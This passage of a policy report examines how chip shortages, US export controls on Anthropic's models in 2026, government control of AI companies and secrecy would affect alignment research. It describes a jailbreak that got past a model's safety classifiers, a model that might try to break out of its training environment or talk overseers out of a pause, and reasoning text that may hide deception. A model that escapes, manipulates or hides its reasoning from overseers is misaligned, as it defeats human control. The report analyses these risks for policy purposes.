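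### Older models and better algorithms

Pace is an imperfect measure of progress in alignment research, because findings can go out of date or fail to carry over from the small models that researchers would use if they were short of chips. In the example where alignment research keeps 76% of its pace and capability research keeps 50%, alignment loses its advantage if the shortage makes another third of its findings useless for frontier models.

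During the shortage, this problem may be smaller than usual, because frontier models would also change more slowly and each finding would stay relevant for longer. The risk would be greater when chip deliveries resumed. Gan notes that unused compute builds up during a pause in research, so developers pass through dangerous levels of capability faster afterward. A war that destroyed the fabs would not leave spare chips, but a short blockade might be followed by a rush of delayed deliveries. Methods developed during the shortage would then have to work on much stronger models with little time for testing.

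Capability researchers would also adapt by putting more effort into algorithms that do more with the same chips. Epoch AI points out that companies can continue to research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. This suggests that *e* would be highest in the first months of a shortage, when researchers have to abandon planned experiments, and would fall as they found experiments that need less compute. The better algorithms would remain when chip supplies recovered, so capabilities could catch up quickly. And if a new algorithm changed how models work internally, interpretability researchers might have to rebuild their tools.

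### The case that a shortage buys time

The argument that a shortage would help alignment comes from proposals to slow AI deliberately. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose making companies move compute out of capability research. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. The company in their example spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so the cap would cut that share by slightly more than three quarters, close to the loss in the worked example.

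Gan's model allows a rough calculation of how much alignment work researchers could do during such a delay. It covers the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. In the reference case, this period lasts 18 months and compute doubles every six months. If a war froze compute at the start of the period, the same progress would take about 32 months.

Alignment researchers would have 14 more months, but in peacetime their compute would have been growing too. With *a* at 0.2 and a constant share, they would do 42% more work by the end of the period than in peacetime. If their share fell to 2% at the start, they would still do 18% more. With *a* at 0.5 and a constant share, they would do exactly as much as in peacetime, because the extra months would only offset their slower pace. With *a* at 0.5 and a 2% share, they would do 37% less, despite having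 nearly twice as long.

Extra time also means people spend longer living with models that are already dangerous. Gan finds that slower capability research still lowers the total risk in the main case, because safety researchers learn enough during the delay to outweigh the longer exposure. If their work is less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumes, a slowdown raises the total risk.

A war is also a poor substitute for a deliberate slowdown. In Larsen and Dean's example, research other than capability work grows from 4% of compute to 11% as capability research shrinks. In a war, both kinds of research would probably shrink. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to agree on more durable rules, which governments fighting over Taiwan could hardly do.

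### The case that it destroys the lead

The opposing argument is about which developers a shortage slows. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals and willing to use that lead to work on alignment before building anything more dangerous. If a shortage halves everyone's pace, the rivals need a year to reach the point where the American company is now, and the lead becomes more useful. If it halves only the American company's pace, the rivals catch up in a year even if the company never pauses for alignment work.

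*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is built around such a choice. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In one ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to slow down and build a safer model. In the other, it races on and humans lose control. A calculation posted online later in 2025 added an invasion of Taiwan to the story. In this version, OpenBrain starts with about nine times as much compute as DeepCent. The invasion then cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, while the US government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' chips.

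With an *e* of 0.5, the American lead survives unless China steals OpenBrain's model. If China steals it in January 2027, the lead is eight months after a November 2026 invasion and three months after a March 2026 invasion. The author considers three months too short for the safer ending. With an *e* of 1, the two companies end up tied in some versions. In this calculation, an invasion helps China more when research responds more strongly to compute.

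Neither invasion happened, but the calculation has a more serious weakness. Its author expects a war to leave both countries with only their domestic chips, but the simulation cuts deliveries only to OpenBrain, while DeepCent's compute still grows fivefold every year. China is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, so it might well lose less than the United States, but it would very likely lose some of its supply. The calculation shows what happens if only the leader runs short, and is little help in predicting the effects of a shortage that affects both.

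Followers also have the advantage of being able to copy the leader. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models took about 10% of research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. Most of the rest went to finding out what works. A company that learns this from the leader can skip many of the experiments and would suffer less from a shortage. MiniMax's higher percentage fits that explanation but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

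Copying also makes the follower dependent on the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This is a good reply to the claim that any American slowdown hands the lead to China. It is weaker if Chinese developers have more compute than their American rivals, since they could then do the exploratory research themselves.

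A lead helps alignment only if the company holding it is willing to slow down for safety. According to Gan, Anthropic has said that it delayed releases and limited access to some models so that its safety measures could keep pace. But The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* also reports that the company warned that a slowdown by one developer could backfire if less cautious ones carry on. In a war over Taiwan, a company's managers would have more reason to believe this, and their government would probably not let them slow down.

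## What happened when two leading models were cut off in June 2026?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for all customers because the US government had forbidden it to let foreigners use them. The shutdown is the closest thing yet to a real test of how alignment research is affected when a government cuts off access to a frontier model.

### From launch to shutdown

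Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use it to repair weaknesses in their own systems. Everyone else got Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one of that version's main protections, a set of smaller AI systems called classifiers that monitor each conversation and block what look like requests for help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

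The company was already on bad terms with the government. It had wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the shutdown to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. That week Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, to help review the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), the NSA believed users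 could remove Fable 5's safeguards.

Accounts of Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the government spent hours in talks early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

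The models came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June Lutnick let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days.

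### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law under which the Commerce Department restricts exports of civilian technology with military uses. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, he relied on the Act's power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation under the Act that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

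The department used these powers through an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This time, the department required a licence for access by any foreign person anywhere, according to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

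The deemed-export rule, which counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, extended the order to people inside the country. Researchers can be prosecuted for breaking the rule. In 2008 a court convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor who had let foreign students see research done for the US Air Force. *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (lifearchitect, 2026) lists the case as the first such prosecution of an individual. Citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons. A rumour spread that the order had locked out Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that this was wrong because he has a green card. The order did cover colleagues on temporary work visas.

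The order restricted access by nationality, so it covered even a Canadian working in Chicago. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the order took effect immediately, and violations could bring criminal penalties, the company shut out everyone. If the order had been based on location, Anthropic could probably have blocked most foreign users and kept serving Americans.

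The legal basis was weak, at least for ordinary customers. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export. Fable 5 users receive the model's answers, not its parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the department's best reply, which is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, known as distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export.

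But the essay makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work directly with the parameters, since giving someone the parameters probably does release technology. This matters for alignment research because most interpretability work needs the parameters. A court could reject the June order as it applied to customers and still let the government bar foreign interpretability researchers from the models they study.

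An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. It could use the same theory against another model unless a court or Congress rejects it.

### Was the model dangerous?

The letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions. Officials said afterwards that the jailbreak gave the public access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities and that Anthropic did not take the problem seriously enough, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Another official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" in a Politico interview quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

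Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws. It also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company also says the government explicitly approved the launch.

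The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical point. In one case Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic supplied most of this evidence, including Moussouris's copy of the report, and officials may have had classified information.

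Fear of Chinese access explains the order's ban on foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos and could try to copy it. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, though a source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut the company off when asked.

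Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn. A research group planning around such an order would need to know the same things.

### What researchers lost

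| Group | Fable 5 access restored | Mythos 5 access restored |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including most outside researchers | 1 July | Never had it |
| Approved US organisations | 1 July | 26 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | 30 June | 26 June |
| Glasswing partners abroad | 1 July | Still under discussion on 30 June |

No alignment researcher seems to have published a first-hand account of what the shutdown did to their work. The closest is a New York Times passage, reposted by longform.social, that describes a flurry of messages in Anthropic employees' group chats as managers gave changing explanations. Engineers asked one another whether the order would harm the company's plan to go public. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* recounts how the group's security researchers helped draft an open letter against the order, but the group's statement is a protest, not a report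 of lost work.

The silence may mean that little was lost. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have built a project around it. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a team using them to test an oversight method could carry on. Businesses already using Fable 5 in their daily work were worse off, and some had to stop mid-task.

The order probably did more damage inside Anthropic. Axios reports that many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. Those without green cards could not legally use either model for two weeks, even if they had helped to build it. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic had to suspend its own access altogether. Anthropic's statements mention only customers and users, so it is unclear whether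 its American staff kept access. The post's main concern is that the order shortened a safety-focused company's lead, which may be only months long.

Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggested that the order could slow AI development and that some people who fear AI might have welcomed it. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise argues that restricting a model around its release does not slow frontier AI development. Such an order therefore does little to help alignment research keep pace with capability research, which is the third test. It takes the newest model away from outsiders who might find problems in it, while the company can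 keep building the next one.

Chatham House also notes that the restrictions shut out safety institutes outside the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but lost access to the model three days after launch. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating access to Mythos, then lost it within days of getting the offer.

The old arrangements did not fully return when the order ended. As part of its settlement with Washington, Anthropic promised US agencies earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside their testers, and compute for government research. In September it released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, although similar American organisations did get it, according to Financial Times reporting cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.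 However, the institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes a test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. British access now seems to vary from one release to the next, which makes it hard to plan a long study.

### Could Britain manage alone?

The shutdown started an argument in Britain about depending on American AI. In July, Oxford researchers told members of Parliament that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) explains that foreign cloud companies own most of the servers and run the software that manages them, so they or their governments could make the machines unusable from abroad. The Oxford figure measures Britain's exposure to a much harsher order than the US one in June, which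 affected two models and left British data centres alone.

The researchers want the UK to secure its own compute for critical national functions. They also propose building advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, the way European countries built Airbus.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey are more sceptical about building frontier models. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, not counting the staff and know-how, which money alone does not buy. They argue that a determined country can always build last year's model, but it will still be behind. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that an industry group including the British defence company BAE Systems still plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

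Woodward and Rogoyski favour cheaper measures. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a country can run open-weight or licensed models on computers it controls. For tens of millions a year, it can employ people to test models independently. They also favour access guarantees negotiated between governments, but concede in discussing satellite navigation that guarantees might not be enough. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could not be sure that the United States would never switch off GPS.

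Their advice is mainly about cyber defence and fits alignment research less well. A hospital that loses Fable 5 may be able to find holes in its network with an open-weight model instead, but an evaluator who wants to know whether Fable 5 deceives its users has to test Fable 5. British compute would let alignment researchers continue many other projects, but the access guarantee matters most for testing a specific model. RUSI expects the problem to grow because outside evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated.

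### A longer order

An 18-day interruption is short for a research project, but the damage would grow quickly if the interruption lasted longer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, less than three months after Mythos 5. If the June order had lasted a year and covered each new version, outsiders would probably have fallen several versions behind.

Peacetime also made the order easier to reverse. The government's main public complaint was about a jailbreak, which Anthropic could fix with a new classifier. In a war, officials would worry more about foreigners having the model at all, which a classifier can't fix. Anthropic could also appeal to allies, Congress and its customers, who would have less influence in wartime. US organisations that defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back first, and partners abroad were still waiting when the controls ended, which suggests that partners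 abroad would also wait longest in a war.

The obvious precautions would not have helped much either. Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have preserved access, because the order applied to Anthropic and the model disappeared from every platform at once. Switching to another American developer would have worked for existing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but not for the newest. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners.

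## What would government control of the AI companies change?

The June order determined who could use two finished models, but Anthropic could still choose what to study and what to build next. Fuller government control would cover those choices too. It could give alignment researchers more time and a guaranteed supply of chips, but it could also redirect their work towards military needs and exclude colleagues who are not American citizens.

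### From testing agreements to a state project

Governments can do a great deal to control AI companies without seizing them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that Washington will move in stages. At first, companies would report on their large computing clusters and let the government test their models, so that officials can see what is happening. Next, officials would gain a say over training runs, releases and users. After that, companies would run classified projects, give the government priority on their computers and keep some models in secure buildings. Nationalization would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis struck.

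| Form of control | Who decides what to research | Who may see the models | Who may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company | Customers the company chooses, and government testers | Anyone |
| Conditional release | The company, though officials may limit some training | Officials help choose the first users | Anyone |
| Defence integration | The company and its government customers | Only cleared staff see the classified models | Anyone, but cleared staff must keep secrets for life |
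| Single state project | Project leaders who answer to the president | Cleared staff and approved agencies | Probably anyone, with the same duty of secrecy |

The last column changes least because American employees can normally resign. But an alignment researcher who left a classified project could not use or discuss what they had learned there. The government might also bar former staff from working for foreign rivals or, in an extreme case, require current staff to stay.

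According to the Cairo Review, the United States will probably stop short of owning AI companies and treat them much like arms manufacturers. A direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property and the constitution that courts could not settle quickly. Military dependence on frontier models and a geopolitical shock are among the events that could push Washington further, and a war over Taiwan could easily bring both.

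### The legal tools

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the act's powers vary greatly in strength. One part lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests. Another lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which agencies do routinely. The broadest powers let the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and force a company to accept a contract. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the 1950s, though both Trump and Biden redirected medical supplies during the pandemic.

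Allocation matters most for compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that the government might use the Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. It would then control frontier development without owning any company. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

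The Act might also let the government change how a model behaves. Rozenshtein distinguishes between ordering a company to sell an existing model without its usual contractual limits and ordering it to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks. The first order has a reasonable legal basis. The retraining order looks more like an order for a new product, which companies can normally reject unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, and it might also violate the company's freedom of speech. But retraining would be much worse for an alignment team, because the people who trained the model to refuse would be the obvious ones to undo that training.

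A company that ignored an order would risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects companies to comply under protest and immediately challenge the order in court. The Act also needs regular renewal, and the extension in force in February 2026 ran only through September.

Procurement rules give officials financial influence over companies, because a government department can set conditions for its suppliers or exclude them. Export law can stop a company from serving foreigners or employing them on restricted work, as the June order showed.

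The government would find it harder to classify a private company's discoveries than government research. The Atomic Energy Act restricts private nuclear research, but Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for AI. Any ban on publishing AI papers would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government tried several of these tools in 2026. Anthropic's contract to sell its Claude models to the Pentagon barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*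 (2026).

The next day the administration apparently dropped that threat and chose a different punishment, according to the legal publication Lawfare. It announced that it would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and ban its products across the government. The Pentagon formally applied the label on 3 March, and three days later it ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In May, government lawyers defended the designation while other officials looked for ways to adopt the company's most powerful model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA.

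Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts split on them. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the wider ban. She wrote that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" based mainly on Anthropic's criticism of its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court was likely to agree to do so.

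The majority in the September ruling accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Under that reasoning, a model that refuses dangerous orders can count as a defective product. The court did not tell Anthropic to change its models or its research, but the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Any developer that wants military contracts now has a financial reason to study obedience more than refusal.

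### The June testing framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which testing would be voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA director decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

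The word "voluntary" soon became doubtful. The order against Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6 followed within the month, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch of OpenAI's model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, found that officials had begun deciding which organisations got the newest models first, as Anthropic and OpenAI used to do. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

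Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, and makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounts to a licence, but a company that has watched the government take a competitor's models offline is unlikely to refuse a request. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion.

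The system has a weak legal foundation. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that would support compulsory licensing, so courts would quickly block an open attempt to require licenses. Informal pressure is harder to challenge because a company that agrees to a request has nothing to sue over. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and by mid-October outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could prevent Britain's AI Security Institute from testing models before release.

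The framework currently does little for alignment research. The order directs officials to measure how well models can hack, but does not mention testing whether models deceive users or resist correction. It calls for trusted partners who can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which might exclude a nonprofit that studies deception. Still, government testers now see some models before anyone else outside the company, and they could add alignment tests without a new law.

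### How China steers its companies

China's government has more power over its AI companies and less need to seize them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Companies must register their models, follow data rules and submit to cybersecurity reviews. Officials can also influence them through the Communist Party, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned companies and the allocation of compute.

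The Chinese government has a reason to be careful about taking over AI companies, since the country's leading developers depend on young engineers, commercial customers and open research networks. A company that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with plenty of state compute. So the government promises better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes in its policy documents.

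A crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threatened China's compute, could change that. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably respond first with tighter licensing, compulsory government access, direct instructions to companies and limits on foreign use of their models. The limits on foreign use would matter most to alignment researchers abroad, because many of them study Chinese open-weight models. Researchers inside China would probably keep their jobs but have less freedom to choose their questions or work with foreigners.

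### Would one state project be safer?

Supporters of a single project argue that competition makes companies careless. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A government that ran the only American project could adopt one set of danger thresholds and stop when a model crossed them, without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

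The government could also protect models better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. Better security would help an American developer keep the lead it would need to slow down safely.

A merger could also free up compute for safety research, if the project's leaders chose that over faster capability research. Suppose three equal companies merge and the pace of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes. If the project keeps all three companies' capability compute on capability research, it will advance about 1.7 times as fast as each company did. If it advances only as fast as one of them did, it can release two-thirds of that compute. In Gan's reference case, that is more than six times the compute the three companies together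 used for safety research. The calculation ignores what competitors learn from one another.

Their choice would probably reflect why the government had started the project. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. The people running a project with that aim would have the authority to slow down but little desire to. The project could also alarm Beijing. The Cairo Review warns that each government already tends to see the other's control over AI companies as preparation for war.

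Military leaders need models that follow orders reliably and do not fail in combat, so work on those problems would probably be well funded. They have less reason to pay for research on when a model should refuse an order, or on risks that may be ten years away.

A single project would also lose the benefit of several safety teams with different methods and employers. When one company's method fails, another can notice, as Amazon did with Fable 5's safeguards. Some staff would refuse to join a military project, and those most worried about AI might be among the first to leave.

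The events of 2026 support the sceptics. The US government used its new influence to expand military use of AI models, restrict foreign access to them and test them for hacking ability, but not to slow the development of more capable ones. Another administration might act differently, but a war would push any administration in the same direction.

### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a state project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. The proposals are suggestions informed by semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. No government has tried them together on an AI project.

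| Feature | How it would work | Use for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report regularly, after each large increase in compute and when a model shows a listed ability | Warnings reach the project's leaders quickly |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can stop a training run for a short time | Researchers get time to investigate |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts approve new training runs and uses of models | People who understand the evidence have binding votes |
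| Audit and risk monitoring | One team looks for flaws in safety methods and another estimates the risk of catastrophe | Internal critics partly replace competing companies |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track foreign progress and plan for crises | Leaders are less likely to rush because of a false alarm |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | An agreed slowdown becomes more practical |
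| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do and approves a list of safety work for them | Alignment gets a share of the automated labour |

Under the pause protocol, an evaluator who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. That colleague would have no contact with the model, so the model could not talk them out of it. The evaluator might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board a few hours later.

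Before training resumed, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to continue training. The board would also need to approve a safety case by a supermajority before a model's initial training, its later training, its use inside the project and any new permissions. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to make a watertight case for very advanced models before training them, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

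The board is the most important feature and perhaps the hardest to get. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee on nuclear policy but had no vote. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is better protected because the Senate confirms its members and no party can hold more than three of its five seats. But the Department of Energy can reject its advice. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board's decisions to be binding, which would take an act of Congress. In a war, a president could start the project by order and leave the board for later.

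Automated research could also outpace human review. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The proposed answer is a hard limit on the speed-up. This would keep alignment research from falling behind, but a government that feared a Chinese breakthrough would be strongly tempted to raise the limit.

### The day of a takeover

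The first disruption to an alignment team would come from requiring security clearances. The US government normally gives them only to citizens, and the checks can take months. This is stricter than the June order, which did not apply to green-card holders. On a team of ten citizens, four green-card holders and six people on work visas, an order like the one in June would stop the six visa holders from using the restricted models. A clearance requirement would stop all 20 on the first day, and the ten non-citizens might never regain access.

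The project's leaders could limit the disruption by letting existing staff continue working during clearance checks, or by leaving older models unclassified. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests putting the verification project outside the main one, with foreign partners and looser clearance rules. Some of the excluded researchers could work there, although designing checks on AI chips is a different job from finding out whether a model is lying.

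Government control would also change who the alignment team reports to. Its lead, who now answers to company executives, might answer to a project director with a deadline from the White House. If that director also controlled the lead's budget and promotion, the lead might be slow to report problems with a model. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes letting staff raise technical objections through a separate panel, with a representative speaking for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Existing law might not fully protect these staff from retaliation, especially if they worked for a contractor.

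Outside testers would lose their access unless somebody renewed it. The government could give security clearances to American evaluators from METR or Redwood Research, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as sources of experts for the board. But those experts would have to keep the project's secrets, leaving fewer independent critics in a field of perhaps 750 people. Foreign institutes would need an agreement between governments, which could take longer to negotiate than the project's next model would take to train.

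## What does secrecy do to safety research?

A government that took control of AI companies would classify at least part of their work, and the effect on alignment research would depend on which part. Officials could classify a model's parameters, its training methods, or what researchers have learned about its safety.

### Parameters, methods and findings

AI companies already keep the parameters of most frontier models secret, so outsiders have to do most of their interpretability work on open-weight models. The companies have a good reason for this secrecy, because a model is a file and a thief who copies it has the finished product.

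Secret training methods make test results harder to interpret. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text for signs of deception. If a company has rewarded a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the text may hide what the model is doing, and outsiders can't tell whether to trust it unless they know how the company trained the model. Several companies have reported training on this text by accident, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter whose author works at METR.

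Keeping safety findings secret does the most direct harm, because other developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about and may spend months rediscovering it.

METR ran into some of these problems in peacetime, with companies that had agreed to help. In 2026 it assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to Planned Obsolescence, every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, so METR could ask about particular dangers but couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact whatever they liked. For months only a few METR staff could discuss all the evidence, and when they could talk to a wider group, their colleagues raised many new considerations. One employee who tested a company's defences from the inside hid his progress from his own manager for three weeks.

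### Oak Ridge, 1944

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, took compartmentalization much further. According to the Nuclear Museum, its managers forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone but designated supervisors. Physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bomb. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238.

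The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos in his twenties, described what went wrong three decades later in a talk called *Los Alamos From Below*. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in its samples, so Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist, insisted on going there to help. The Army at first refused because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. At Oak Ridge, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

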